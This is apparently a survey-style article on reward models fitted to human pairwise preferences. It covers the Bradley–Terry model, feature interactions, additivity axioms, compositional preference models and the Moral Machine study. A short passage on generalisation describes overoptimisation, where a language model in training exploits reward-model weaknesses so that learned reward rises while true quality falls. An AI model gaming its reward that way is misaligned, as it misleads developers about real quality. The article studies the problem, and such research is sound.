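# Feature interactions in reward models learned from human preferences, and their cost to generalisation

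## Reward models, features and interactions

A reward model is a function that gives an option a numerical score. Engineers fit it to records of human choices, so that the options people prefer score higher than those they turn down. The options may be two answers from a chatbot, two ways for a robot to cross a room, or two patients competing for one place in a treatment programme. Reward models are best known from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train an AI system to score well on the reward model. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) list language models, continuous control, games, robotics and image generation among the uses of RLHF. They trace the modern form of RLHF to 2011, when two groups independently proposed inferring an objective from comparisons between behaviours.

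Comparisons are popular because they are easy to make. A person who could not write an ideal answer, and would struggle to score an answer out of ten, can usually still tell which of two answers is better. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that qualities like tone and politeness have no single correct response for a system to copy, but people can compare responses on them.

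The simplest way to score an option is to give points for each of its properties separately and add them up, but this method can't represent every human preference. For example, a reader may want more detail in a correct answer and less in a wrong one, and no separate score for detail can capture both. A reward model can let one property change the value of another, but this flexibility makes it generalise less well to cases unlike its training data. Researchers have tried several ways of limiting this flexibility.

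### From comparisons to rewards

The usual bridge between rewards and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed in 1952. If options A and B have rewards r(A) and r(B), the probability that a person picks A is

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)).

The logistic (or sigmoid) function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, while a lead of 1 gives 0.73, a lead of 2 gives 0.88 and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. Inverting the formula shows that the reward difference equals the log-odds of the choice, log(P / (1 − P)).

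The data for fitting are n comparisons, each with a winner w and a loser l. The fitting procedure looks for the reward function with the smallest average loss:

L(r) = −(1/n) Σ log σ(r(wᵢ) − r(lᵢ)).

Suppose the reward model currently scores A 1 point higher than B. The comparison adds 0.31 to the training loss if the person chose A and 1.31 if they chose B. Each training step raises the winner's score relative to the loser's, in proportion to the probability the model gave the loser, which is 0.27 if A won and 0.73 if B won. If 73 people in 100 choose A, these pushes balance when the difference in scores is about 1, so training settles there.

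A feature is a measurable property of an option, such as an answer's correctness or a patient's number of dependents. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the difference between two rewards is the same weighted sum of the feature differences. Learning the reward from preferences is then a logistic regression on those differences, as Liu and colleagues note. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) credits Springall with modelling preferences using a linear combination of features in 1973, and De Soete and Winsberg with using splines (flexible curves in place of straight lines) in 1993.

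Reward models for language models also usually end in a weighted sum. The developer replaces the last layer of a language model with a single linear output, applied to the network's internal representation of the prompt and answer, which is 4,096 numbers in LLaMA 7B and 8,192 in LLaMA 70B. These numbers are complicated functions of the whole text, so a reward that is linear in them can still treat detail differently in right and wrong answers. Whether a reward model is additive therefore depends on the choice of features, and the question is mostly worth asking about features that a person could name and check.

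Choices determine only the differences between rewards, so adding 10 to every score changes none of the predicted preferences. In RLHF, people compare answers to the same prompt, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) includes a proof that adding any amount that depends only on the prompt also leaves every preference probability unchanged. A reward of 7 therefore means nothing by itself, and an answer that scores 7 on one prompt is not necessarily better than an answer that scores 5 on another. According to *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), a unique solution requires a normalisation, such as making the rewards sum to zero, and a connected set of comparisons, in which some chain links every option to every other. *ResponseRank* (2025) extends this point to rewards built on features, where scores are comparable only between options or features that similar training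 comparisons connect. If a data set compares poems only with poems and proofs only with proofs, the difference in reward between poems and proofs is undetermined.

Bradley–Terry also assumes that the log-odds of people's choices add up along a chain, which can be false. If people pick A over B with probability 0.73 and B over C with probability 0.88, the assumption implies that they pick A over C with probability 0.95. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, work out which preferences have this structure and what the fit recovers from the rest. When preferences lack the structure, minimising the loss yields the Bradley–Terry model closest to them on average over the pairs in the data, so the same people could produce a different reward if they were shown different pairs. The formula also gives each option a reward that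 doesn't depend on the other option, so A's length cannot count for more because B is short. A Bradley–Terry reward can therefore represent interactions only between features of one option, or between an option and its prompt.

### Main effects and interactions

Take answers that are either brief or detailed, and either wrong or correct, with these rewards:

| | Wrong | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Brief | 0 | 2 |
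| Detailed | −1 | 3 |
| Effect of adding detail | −1 | +1 |

Correctness adds 2 points to a brief answer and 4 to a detailed one. Detail helps a correct answer but harms a wrong one, perhaps because a long wrong answer wastes more of the reader's time. Under Bradley–Terry, people choosing between a brief and a detailed answer pick the detailed one with probability 0.73 if both are correct, and the brief one with the same probability if both are wrong.

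An additive model, which statisticians also call a generalised additive model (GAM), expresses the reward as a sum of functions that each depend on one feature. For two features, Gao and Sun (2026), in *Beyond Interaction Scores*, write it as F(a, b) = c + α(a) + β(b). The functions α and β can have any shape, but the effect of one feature cannot depend on the value of the other. Such a dependence is called an interaction. The table contains one, and no additive model can reproduce it because the effect of detail would have to be both +1 and −1.

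The double difference puts a number on it. Write r(d, c), with d = 1 for a detailed answer and c = 1 for a correct one:

r(1,1) − r(1,0) − r(0,1) + r(0,0) = 3 − (−1) − 2 + 0 = 2.

This is the effect of detail among correct answers (+1) minus its effect among wrong answers (−1), which is 2. The effect of correctness among detailed answers (4) minus its effect among answers without detail (2) gives the same number. Epidemiologists apply the same formula to disease risks and call it the "interaction contrast". Hu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Identification of an additive interaction using parameter regularization and model selection*, note that the contrast is zero exactly when each factor has the same effect at both levels of the other.

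Pairwise choices are enough to recover the double difference, even though they determine the rewards only up to an added constant. The constant cancels because two terms are added and two are subtracted, and anything that depends on correctness alone cancels too. An experimenter who only ever showed people two correct answers, or two wrong ones, would learn nothing about how much correctness is worth, but would still find log-odds of +1 and −1 in favour of detail, and the double difference is the gap between them, 2. The same arithmetic applies to features of the prompt, such as whether the user asked a medical question. Both answers share that feature, so the choices don't reveal its own contribution to the reward, but they do reveal its interactions with features of the answers.

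A main effect is the part of a feature's contribution that does not depend on the other features. Its size is harder to define than that of an interaction. To isolate an interaction, Gao and Sun subtract the row mean and the column mean from each cell, then add back the overall mean. In the table, the overall mean is 1. Wrong and correct answers average −0.5 and 2.5, so correctness has a main effect of 3. Detail changes the reward of every answer, but its main effect is zero because brief and detailed answers both average 1. This leaves an interaction of +0.5 in the brief-wrong and detailed-correct cells and −0.5 in the other two.

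These figures weight all four cells equally. If nine in ten answers are correct and the averages are weighted accordingly, the main effect of detail becomes 0.8. A regression with the usual 0/1 coding, r = −d + 2c + 2dc, gives detail a coefficient of −1, which is its effect among wrong answers only. The double difference is 2 under all these conventions, so it is safer to report.

Features with more than two values have one double difference for each choice of two rows and two columns, and they interact if any of these is non-zero. Larger groups of features can also interact. For example, detail might help only when the answer is correct and the user is an expert. *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction* (2021) gives the general definition that a group of features interacts when the original function cannot be written as a sum of functions that each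 leave out one member of the group.

Whether two features interact also depends on the scale of measurement. If detail adds 1 to the reward and correctness adds 2, the four combinations have rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3, with no interaction. The corresponding win rates against a brief, wrong answer are 0.50, 0.73, 0.88 and 0.95. Their double difference is −0.16, because win rates flatten out as they approach 1. In one of the cases simulated by Hu and colleagues, the double difference is positive. Two risk factors multiply the odds of a disease by 4 and by 5 separately, and by 20 together. Their measure of excess risk is 12, where additivity would give 0. On the log-odds scale, which Bradley–Terry rewards use, there is no interaction, because log 20 equals log 4 plus log 5.

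The choice of scale also matters in practice. *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests* (Costantino, Fonseca and colleagues, 2026) examined how genetic scores interact with sex across 32 traits in UK Biobank, a large British health database. Of 188 interactions that were statistically significant on the default scale, 46% lost their significance under some power or logarithmic transformation of the trait. If a factor raises the outcome in one setting and lowers it in another, however, no order-preserving change of scale can remove the interaction. The four-cell table shows such a reversal, because detail switches from harmful to helpful. A table with values 0, 1, 2 and 4 does not, and rescaling the 4 to a 3 would make it additive. In reward models, interactions are defined on the reward scale, which the logistic function in Bradley–Terry fixes. Claims about interactions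 that change the size of an effect but not its direction therefore depend on that function being roughly right.

### Three kinds of generalisation

A reward model is useful only if it predicts choices outside its training data, and new data can differ from the training data in different ways. In the mildest case, the new comparisons come from the same source, with the same sort of people comparing the same sort of options. For example, a developer might train on some comparisons among all four kinds of answer in the table, then test on other comparisons among the same four.

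A reward model generalises to new combinations if it predicts rewards correctly for feature values that each appeared in training but never together. For example, the training data might include brief correct answers and detailed wrong ones, but no detailed correct ones. The reward predicted for a detailed correct answer then depends on the functional form of the model.

Reward models also face new tasks, new people and optimised outputs. Optimised outputs arise because developers train language models to score highly on the reward model. Liu and colleagues warn that a language model in training may drift from its starting point and exploit weaknesses of the reward model, which is why the standard training objective subtracts a penalty for drifting. If training optimises the learned reward too hard, that reward keeps rising while true quality falls, which is called overoptimisation.

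A random train–test split, in which the developer shuffles the comparisons and sets some aside, measures only generalisation to new cases, because shuffling gives the test set roughly the same mixture of options, people and feature combinations as the training set. Twenty yes-or-no features make over a million combinations, so a few test cases will have combinations that were absent from training, but these have little effect on the overall accuracy. In *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) reviewed 257 papers on evaluation and treat the split as what determines which form of generalisation a test measures.

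Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020), in *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, argued that random splits make language systems look better than they are. They also tested deliberately biased splits, such as training on short sentences and testing on long ones, and found that even the worst of these often understated the error on newly collected data. They preferred using several independent test sets.

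Testing a model on new combinations of features requires choosing the features and excluding some of their combinations from training. *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain* (2021) describes a "composition" split that does this by removing from training every image in one corner of the grid of factor values. Performance dropped sharply compared with random splits. These were image models, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about reward models, but the design can be applied to them directly.

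Most of the evidence on reward models concerns changes of wording and task. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models with a linear output on general chat preferences, starting from six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. Average accuracy was 75% on held-out comparisons from the same data set, 67% after GPT-4.1 had paraphrased or translated the answers, and 62% on mathematics and code. The models they trained on mathematics reached 97% on held-out mathematics but only 51%, close to chance, on chat and code. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) collects results in which replacing some words of the answers with random ones cut accuracy from 72.3% to 65.7%, and translating the prompts cut it to 70.3%.

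The 97% result did not predict the 51% result, which is good reason to distrust a random split as a guide to performance on data from other sources. However, these experiments do not isolate the effect of new feature combinations. Paraphrasing changes the wording but leaves correctness and most other nameable features alone, while moving from mathematics to chat changes nearly everything. Attributing either drop to interactions would require a test that holds out particular combinations of features and keeps the rest fixed.

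## What an additive reward model assumes and what it misses

Suppose that d features describe each option, so that an option is a list of values x = (x₁, …, x_d). A linear reward model gives every feature a fixed weight:

r(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d.

The general additive model lets each feature contribute through a curve of any shape:

r(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_d(x_d).

A person deciding who gets a kidney might care a great deal whether a patient has any dependents, but hardly at all whether the patient has one or two. A curve with values of 0, 1 and 1.1 for zero, one and two dependents can represent that preference, while a fixed weight per dependent cannot. The value of having dependents cannot change with the patient's age in either model.

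In an additive Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of choosing x over y are the sum of the differences fᵢ(xᵢ) − fᵢ(yᵢ), so a feature with the same value in both options contributes nothing. If the model has separate terms for the prompt and the answer, the prompt terms cancel because both answers share the same prompt. The prompt can then affect the prediction only through features that relate it to the answer, such as the answer's relevance to the question.

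### From rules about choices to a sum

Additivity can look like a mere modelling convenience, but it also follows from assumptions about how people choose. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, write H(x, y) for the probability that a person picks x over y, and state these axioms:

1. Complementarity: H(x, y) = 1 − H(y, x), so the order of presentation makes no difference.
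2. Weak transitivity: some continuous function f gives H(x, z) from H(x, y) and H(y, z).
3. Codomain span: for every option x and every probability p strictly between 0 and 1, there is an option y with H(x, y) = p.
4. Noninteractive compositionality: change one feature of x to get y′, a different feature to get y″, and both to get y‴. Then H(x, y′) and H(x, y″) determine H(x, y‴).

The first axiom has almost no content by itself. If the options can be listed, even in an infinite list, any choice probabilities that obey it fit the form H(x, y) = h(r(x) − r(y)) for some functions h and r. The proof gives the options rewards of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, so no two pairs have the same difference and h can be a lookup table with one entry per pair. Even rock, paper and scissors can be given "rewards" of this kind, although each loses to another.

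Weak transitivity and codomain span turn the lookup table into a smooth S-shaped curve. Codomain span makes it possible to break a chain of comparisons into many tiny steps, each slightly better than a coin toss. The steps are interchangeable, so the rule f that joins two stretches of the chain cannot depend on their order. A continuous rule of this kind amounts to addition on some transformed scale:

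σ⁻¹(H(x, z)) = σ⁻¹(H(x, y)) + σ⁻¹(H(y, z)).

For any reference option o, we can define r(x) = σ⁻¹(H(x, o)). By complementarity, reversing a link flips its sign, so H(x, y) = σ(r(x) − r(y)). The curve σ need not be logistic yet. To get the logistic curve, and with it the Bradley–Terry model, Cousins and colleagues add R. Duncan Luce's 1959 assumption that lengthening a menu doesn't change the ratio between the probabilities of choosing any two options already on it.

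Codomain span is a demanding condition. Four kinds of answer produce too few different probabilities to meet it, so the theorem strictly applies only where rewards have no upper or lower bound.

So far r can be any function of the features, but the fourth axiom rules out interactions. If we change x into y one feature at a time, and each change contributes an amount that depends only on that feature, the total is a sum of one-feature functions, which is the additive model. The four-cell table from the previous section fails this condition. When an answer is brief and wrong, adding detail changes the reward by −1 and correcting the answer changes it by +2, so an additive model would predict +1 for doing both. The actual change is +3, and the extra 2 is the double difference.

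As worded, however, the fourth axiom is too weak for the theorem. Let s and t be the amounts of useful examples and useful references in an answer, and suppose the reward is log(s + t), because readers care about the total with diminishing returns. Starting from s = t = 1, raising either one to 3 adds 0.69 to the reward. Raising both adds 1.10, whereas an additive model would give 1.39. The separate effects u and v still always determine the joint effect, which is log(eᵘ + eᵛ − 1), so this reward satisfies all four axioms without being additive. The published proof argues from symmetry that if the separate effects determine the joint effect, the joint effect must be their sum, and that step fails here. The theorem holds if the axiom is read more strongly, to mean that changing a feature shifts the reward by the same amount whatever the other features are.

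Cousins and colleagues regard the first three axioms as desirable properties of a decision, and the fourth as a description that fits only some decisions, perhaps even among those made by the same person. They also offer a conditional version that exempts a few context features.

### The older theory, based on rankings

Economists and psychologists studied additivity long before reward models existed. Gérard Debreu in 1960, and Luce and John Tukey in 1964, worked out when a person's ranking of options with several attributes has an additive representation. Their theory, additive conjoint measurement, uses only which option the person prefers and which options seem equally good, not choice probabilities.

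Bouyssou and Pirlot, in *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM*, show how to build a numerical scale from judgements of indifference alone. A consultant compares offices by commuting time and by the share of clients who live nearby. He is indifferent between a 20-minute commute with 70% of clients nearby and a 25-minute commute with 78%. Starting from 78%, he would need 88% to make up for the same five extra minutes. If those five minutes count as one unit and 70% is set to 0, then 78% has a value of 1 and 88% a value of 2. Repeating the question gives the whole value curve for client access, and a step on that curve can then serve as the unit for measuring the value of commuting time.

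The method works only if five minutes are worth the same to the consultant at 70% as at 78%. More generally, it requires preferential independence, which means that when options share values on some features, those values do not affect how the person ranks the options. In Bouyssou and Pirlot's example, most gourmets violate this because they prefer red wine with beef and white wine with fish, so they have no ranking of wines that holds for every dish.

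Some recent methods for training reward models ask questions that make sense only if this property holds. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two mushrooms they preferred overall, and which they preferred for size and for colour. The answers about size are useful only if the preference holds for mushrooms of every colour, and likewise for the answers about colour. The method also creates extra training data by swapping the values of features that the person did not mention and keeping the original choice as the label. If an unmentioned feature matters in combination with another, some of these labels will be wrong. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that some preferences don't decompose into preferences about features. For example, someone may prefer a football to a basketball without having any views on bounciness, colour or size.

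With three or more features, preferential independence for every subset of them is both necessary and sufficient for an additive representation of the ranking, given some technical conditions. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's textbook of 1976 introduced many decision analysts to this result. Smith and Dyer (2021), in *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions*, explain why it promises less than it seems to. They imagine a person who values a future life by multiplying its quality q, the square root of its length l in years, and a function u of consumption:

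v = q × √l × u.

With u = 1, raising the quality from 0.5 to 1 adds 0.5 to this value if the life lasts one year and 2.5 if it lasts 25 years, so quality and length interact. The ranking still satisfies preferential independence, because the logarithm of the value, log q + ½ log l + log u, is additive and ranks every life in the same order.

The product lacks the property Smith and Dyer call difference independence: an improvement in one feature is equally large whatever the values of the others. This is the stronger reading of noninteractive compositionality, stated for strengths of preference. Smith and Dyer show how easily analysts confuse it with the weaker reading. Asked which quality of life lies halfway between 0.2 and 1, this person would naturally answer 0.6, but the additive model of their ranking puts the halfway point at 0.447. An analyst who uses answers like 0.6 to draw a curve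 for each feature, then adds the curves, can rank lives in the wrong order.

### Which interactions a change of scale removes

An interaction is removable if some order-preserving change of scale makes the reward additive. The standard example is a product of positive features, which the logarithm turns into a sum. The features have to be positive because a negative one can reverse the effect of another. For example, if the reward is quality of life times years lived, and quality is negative for a life worse than death, extra years lower the reward for that life but raise it for others. No order-preserving rescaling can remove this reversal, because it never changes which of two options is better.

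*Additive and multiplicative probabilistic models of infant looking times* gives the usual rule of thumb that some rescaling removes an interaction if and only if the lines in the interaction graph do not cross. For two yes-or-no features the rule is exact, provided that the analyst draws the graph twice, with each feature in turn on the horizontal axis, and checks both graphs for crossings. In the four-cell table, going from brief to detailed takes wrong answers from 0 to −1 and correct ones from 2 to 3, so the lines do not cross when detail is on the horizontal axis. With correctness on that axis, brief answers go from 0 to 2 and detailed ones from −1 to 3, so the lines cross and no rescaling removes the interaction.

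When features have more than two values, an interaction can be impossible to remove even without any reversal. Consider these rewards:

| | Little detail | Some detail | Much detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low clarity | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Medium clarity | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| High clarity | 4 | 6 | 8 |

In the table, more clarity and more detail always increase the reward, but the reward is not additive on any scale. If it were, the first step in detail would be worth more than the first step in clarity, because the 2 in the top row is greater than the 1 below the 0. The second step in detail would also be worth more than the second step in clarity, because 7 is greater than 6. Both steps in detail together would then have to be worth more than both steps in clarity, but the table has 3 for detail and 4 for clarity. Luce and Tukey's theory excludes such patterns with a condition called double cancellation.

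A rescaling also has to work for all the features at once. Stretching high rewards more than low ones, as an exponential does, makes every pair of helpful features seem to reinforce each other. *The geometry of G × E* proves a general version of this for genes and environments. If some interactions reinforce the main effects and others weaken them, no distortion of this type could produce them all from an additive scale.

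Removable interactions still matter for reward models, because these models learn from how often people choose each option as well as which one they prefer. If the product with u = 1 is used as a Bradley–Terry reward, people choose a quality of 1 over a quality of 0.5 with probability 0.62 when both lives last one year, and 0.92 when both last 25 years. If the reward is the logarithm of the product, the probability is 0.67 in both cases. The two rewards rank every life identically, but at most one can match how often people choose each life. Under the first three axioms of Cousins and colleagues, changing the curve σ cannot make the two rewards interchangeable, because the choice probabilities fix the reward scale except for its zero and unit.

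Smith and Dyer report that some economists and decision theorists have long distrusted the concept of strength of preference because it corresponds to no observable choice. A Bradley–Terry model links it to observable choices by treating it as how consistently people choose one option over another. This assumes that people are more consistent when they care more, which may be false if, for example, some comparisons are harder to read.

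A developer who only wants to pick the best of several answers needs the ranking, which the logarithm of the reward preserves. However, training minimises the Bradley–Terry loss, which depends on how accurate the predicted preference probabilities are. The additive model with the lowest loss can therefore misrank options that another additive model would rank correctly.

### The additive fit to the four-cell table

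The least-squares additive approximation to the four-cell table, with equal weight on each cell, uses the main effects calculated earlier as its weights, 3 for correctness and 0 for detail. It predicts 2.5 for every correct answer and −0.5 for every wrong one, regardless of detail. Minimising the Bradley–Terry loss with equal numbers of comparisons between every pair of cells gives almost the same weights, 2.79 for correctness and exactly 0 for detail.

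| | True reward | Additive prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Brief, wrong | 0 | −0.5 |
| Detailed, wrong | −1 | −0.5 |
| Brief, correct | 2 | 2.5 |
| Detailed, correct | 3 | 2.5 |

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of this failure. The additive model always scores correct answers above wrong ones. This ranking is right in the four kinds of comparison where the answers differ in correctness, but in the other two kinds the model does no better than chance. Averaged over all six, it predicts 79% of individual choices, compared with 87% for the true rewards. But training a language model on its scores would not reward adding detail to correct answers or cutting it from wrong ones.

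The weight on detail is zero only because of the mix of correct and wrong answers in the training data. It is +0.8 when nine in ten answers are correct and −0.8 when nine in ten are wrong. Training on easy questions would therefore produce a model that rewards detail even in wrong answers, and training on hard questions would produce one that penalises it even in correct answers, although people's preferences are the same in both cases. An additive model can thus generalise badly because it is too simple, when the new data contain the same combinations of features in different proportions.

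### Compositional preference models

Whether preferences are additive depends on the choice of features, and better features can remove an interaction. Bouyssou and Pirlot report that many decision analysts blame violations of independence on poorly chosen attributes. A gourmet's preferences might be additive if the features are the dish, the wine and how well the two go together. But someone has to think of the third feature and measure it.

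*Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs* (Go, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to score an answer from 1 to 10 on each of 13 questions, such as whether the answer is factually correct, whether it has enough detail to be helpful and whether it is too technical for the person asking. The length of the answer is a fourteenth feature. The method standardises the scores, then fits a logistic regression to the differences in scores between two answers to find the weights that best predict people's choices. The reward is the weighted sum of the scores, so the method learns 14 weights instead of the billions of parameters in a fine-tuned network.

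The experiments used 20,000 comparisons each from HH-RLHF, which contains conversations with an AI assistant, and SHP, which contains replies to Reddit posts. One version used GPT-3.5 to score the features, and the other used Flan-T5-XL, a model with 3 billion parameters. The baseline was a standard reward model, which Go and colleagues made by fine-tuning Flan-T5-XL with a linear output.

Most of the tests used best-of-n sampling, in which a small language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. A larger n makes the reward model's errors more likely to determine which answer is picked. To test robustness, Go and colleagues trained two copies of each design on separate sets of 10,000 comparisons, then picked answers with one copy and scored them with the other. The two standard models' scores diverged as n grew, while the two compositional models' scores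 stayed close together. In another test, the compositional models needed only about 500 comparisons to become consistent. To test generalisation, the researchers picked answers with public reward models that had more training data. The compositional models' scores stayed closer to the public models' scores than the standard models' did.

To test for overoptimisation, Go and colleagues used one of the public reward models in place of true human preferences. They labelled the comparisons with this model, trained each design on the labels, and used a rank correlation to check whether true reward rose along with learned reward as n increased. The correlation is 1 if the two always rise together. In a separate test of quality, the language model Claude 2 compared the answer that each reward model scored highest out of 16 with one chosen at random from the same 16.

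| Reward model | Rank correlation, HH-RLHF | Rank correlation, SHP | Win rate, HH-RLHF | Win rate, SHP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional, GPT-3.5 | 0.997 | 0.981 | 81% | 67% |
| Compositional, Flan-T5 | 0.926 | 0.928 | 74% | 58% |
| Standard | 0.665 | 0.057 | 59% | 56% |

The last two rows are the fair comparison because they use the same underlying language model. For cost reasons, the GPT-3.5 version was given at most 16 candidate answers, while the others were given 256, and its win rates come from a single run. The gap in rank correlation between the Flan-T5 version and the standard model is large on both data sets, which is good evidence that the compositional design was less prone to overoptimisation. The gap in win rate is clear on HH-RLHF, but on SHP it is smaller than the standard errors of about 4 points.

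It is less clear that adding up separate features caused the improvement. With the helpfulness score alone, the Flan-T5 version won 71% of its comparisons on HH-RLHF. Six features raised this to 75%, and all 14 gave 74%, with standard errors of about 3 points. The standard model won 59%, so most of the improvement came from scoring responses with a language model. More data also helped, as the public reward model won 83% with a standard design.

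It is also hard to infer what people value from the learned weights. For the same human choices, readability had a weight of +0.18 with GPT-3.5 as the scorer and −0.12 with Flan-T5. Many of the features overlap, so the regression can shift weight between them with little effect on its predictions.

One of the paper's examples shows an additive model giving credit for detail in a wrong answer. A user asks about the history of the Mona Lisa. One reply correctly attributes it to Leonardo da Vinci, and another says that a "Gian Lorenzo da Sica" painted it in the late 18th century. GPT-3.5 gave both replies the same standardised score for detail, 1.90, which at a weight of 0.235 adds 0.45 to each reward. The false reply's lower factuality score reduced its reward by 0.26, less than the 0.45 it gained for detail. Its total reward was still lower than the correct reply's, partly because GPT-3.5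 also rated it as less helpful. A helpfulness score depends on the whole answer, so it can reflect how detail and correctness interact. A compositional preference model is therefore additive in its 14 scores but need not be additive in the properties those scores describe.

The scoring models in these experiments, GPT-3.5 and Flan-T5, are several generations old. The win rate in the paper rose steadily with the size of the scoring model, so current models would probably do better. The problem the design addresses has persisted. The standard reward models that Razin and colleagues trained on mathematics in 2025 were close to chance on chat and code. Other work also supports simple sums of named features. When Cousins and colleagues predicted people's choices between kidney patients, logistic regression reached 90% and 89% accuracy in two studies, against 89% and 86% for a small neural network.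 Neither result isolates additivity in language-model rewards. Doing so would require keeping the same 14 scores, adding interaction terms, and testing both versions on combinations of scores absent from training.

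## How much interaction human preferences contain

The four-cell table is invented, and interactions in people's actual preferences could be weaker or rarer. One way to find out is to fit an additive model and a more flexible model to the same choices and compare their predictions. This takes a lot of data, because a flexible model fitted to a few thousand choices may predict badly even when the interactions are real. The largest such comparison concerns self-driving cars.

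### The Moral Machine study

Moral Machine was an online game in which people decided whom a self-driving car should kill when it could not spare everyone. It collected about 40 million decisions from over 200 countries. In *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) analysed the 15.2 million decisions in which an empty car had to hit one of two groups of pedestrians. The groups were drawn from 20 types of character, such as a girl, a female doctor, a criminal and a dog. In some dilemmas one group was crossing legally and the other illegally, and in others there was no crossing signal.

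They began with an additive choice model, which gives each side of the road the value

v = u₁n₁ + … + u₂₀n₂₀ + λ₁s + λ₂c.

Here nᵢ is the number of characters of type i, s is 1 if the car must swerve to save that side, and c is 1 if that side is crossing illegally. The probability of saving the left side is σ(v(left) − v(right)), so this "hybrid" model is a Bradley–Terry model with an additive reward and 22 weights. The comparison model was a neural network with over 3,000 parameters, which received the same information and could combine it freely.

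The network's main job was to show where the choice model went wrong. Analysts usually look for the cases in which a model disagrees most with the data, but the data are noisy. If f is the true rate at which people make a choice, y the observed rate and g the model's prediction, then

E[(y − g)²] = E[(f − g)²] + noise variance.

With millions of dilemmas, the largest disagreements are mostly noise. The largest of all came from a dilemma in which 99.4% of 649 people apparently chose to kill four humans to spare a dog and three cats. In 44 closely related dilemmas, between 11% and 26% made that choice, which suggests a fault in the data. Replacing y with the network's prediction removes the noise but adds the network's own error, which is worthwhile once the network has enough data. Agrawal and colleagues call the method scientific regret minimization because it focuses on errors that a better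 model could have avoided. *Automated scientific minimization of regret* (2025) has since automated parts of it.

*Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (2019), a preliminary paper by the same researchers, has a clear example of an avoidable error. A car is heading for a pregnant woman who is crossing illegally, and it can swerve into a cat that is crossing legally. The woman was saved by 78% of people, while the network predicted 80% and the additive model 41%. The additive model subtracts fixed amounts for crossing illegally and for having to swerve, and together these outweigh the difference in value between a woman and a cat. People evidently give those considerations less weight when following them would mean letting a human die to save an animal.

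Agrawal and colleagues fixed such errors by hand in four rounds. They first added six "axes", which record whether a dilemma sets humans against animals, old against young, fat against fit, more against fewer, male against female, or high status against low. The second round added finer axes, such as doctors and pregnant women against other humans. The last two rounds combined the axes with the crossing signal and the car's direction, first in two-way conjunctions and then in three-way ones, such as a car heading for humans crossing illegally in a humans-against-animals dilemma.

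The table gives each model's accuracy and area under the curve (AUC). AUC is the probability that a model predicts a higher chance of saving the left side for a randomly chosen case where people saved it than for a randomly chosen one where they did not. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Model | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Swerving and crossing penalties only | 0.630 | 0.631 |
| Characters only | 0.719 | 0.779 |
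| Hybrid (both) | 0.756 | 0.814 |
| Round 1: six axes | 0.760 | 0.823 |
| Round 2: further axes | 0.764 | 0.825 |
| Round 3: two-way conjunctions | 0.764 | 0.829 |
| Round 4: three-way conjunctions | 0.768 | 0.830 |
| Neural network | 0.768 | 0.833 |
| Lookup table | 0.804 | 0.890 |

Four rounds of extra features raised accuracy by 1.2 percentage points, enough to match the network. The lookup table predicts the majority answer to each dilemma using the same data it is scored on. Its score therefore overstates the highest achievable accuracy, especially for dilemmas that few people answered, and it is unknown how much of the remaining 3.6 points is predictable.

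The axes in the table are themselves interactions, so interactions are present before round 3. A model has to check which of the 20 characters are on each side to tell that a dilemma sets humans against animals. Agrawal and colleagues describe the axes as "at least as complex as twenty-way interactions" of the raw inputs. As an alternative, they gave a regression all the two- and three-way interactions of the hybrid model's features and discarded the insignificant ones. This regression went from 1,562 features to 181 and did worse than the six well-chosen axes, with an accuracy of 0.758 and an AUC of 0.819.

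A Bradley–Terry reward also cannot represent the axes, because they depend on both sides of the road at once. In the final model, the value of saving a cat depends on who would die instead. So the 1.2 points measure everything the additive model misses, of which interactions between features of a single option are only a part.

In the preliminary paper, which used about 12.5 million decisions, the choice models predicted better than the network until the sample reached about 100,000 decisions. So when a neural network fails to beat an additive model on a few thousand choices, as with the kidney patients in the previous section, the preferences may be additive or there may be too little data to tell.

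The test was also fairly easy. Agrawal and colleagues held out whole dilemmas for testing, but they chose them at random, so most were similar to dilemmas in the training data.

### Three preregistered experiments

Searching millions of choices for patterns will turn up some accidental ones. Agrawal and colleagues therefore preregistered predictions about three patterns and tested them on about 2,000 new participants recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk.

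In one experiment, people chose whether to save a dog or a human. The human was a criminal, a homeless man, an old man or an ordinary man. People saved the criminal 63% to 78% of the time, depending on the crossing signal and the car's direction, and the other men 79% to 91% of the time. All 18 comparisons were significant. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that people don't give criminals the special protection over animals that they give other humans.

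The result replicates, but on its own it is weak evidence of an interaction. An additive model that gives criminals a low value would also predict that people save them less often. In that model, the log-odds of saving a criminal over a dog equal the log-odds of saving a criminal over an ordinary man plus those of saving an ordinary man over a dog. The experiment never paired a criminal with another man, so it can't show whether this equality holds. The case for an interaction rests on the original data, where the choice model needed a separate criminals-against-animals feature even though criminals already had their own weight.

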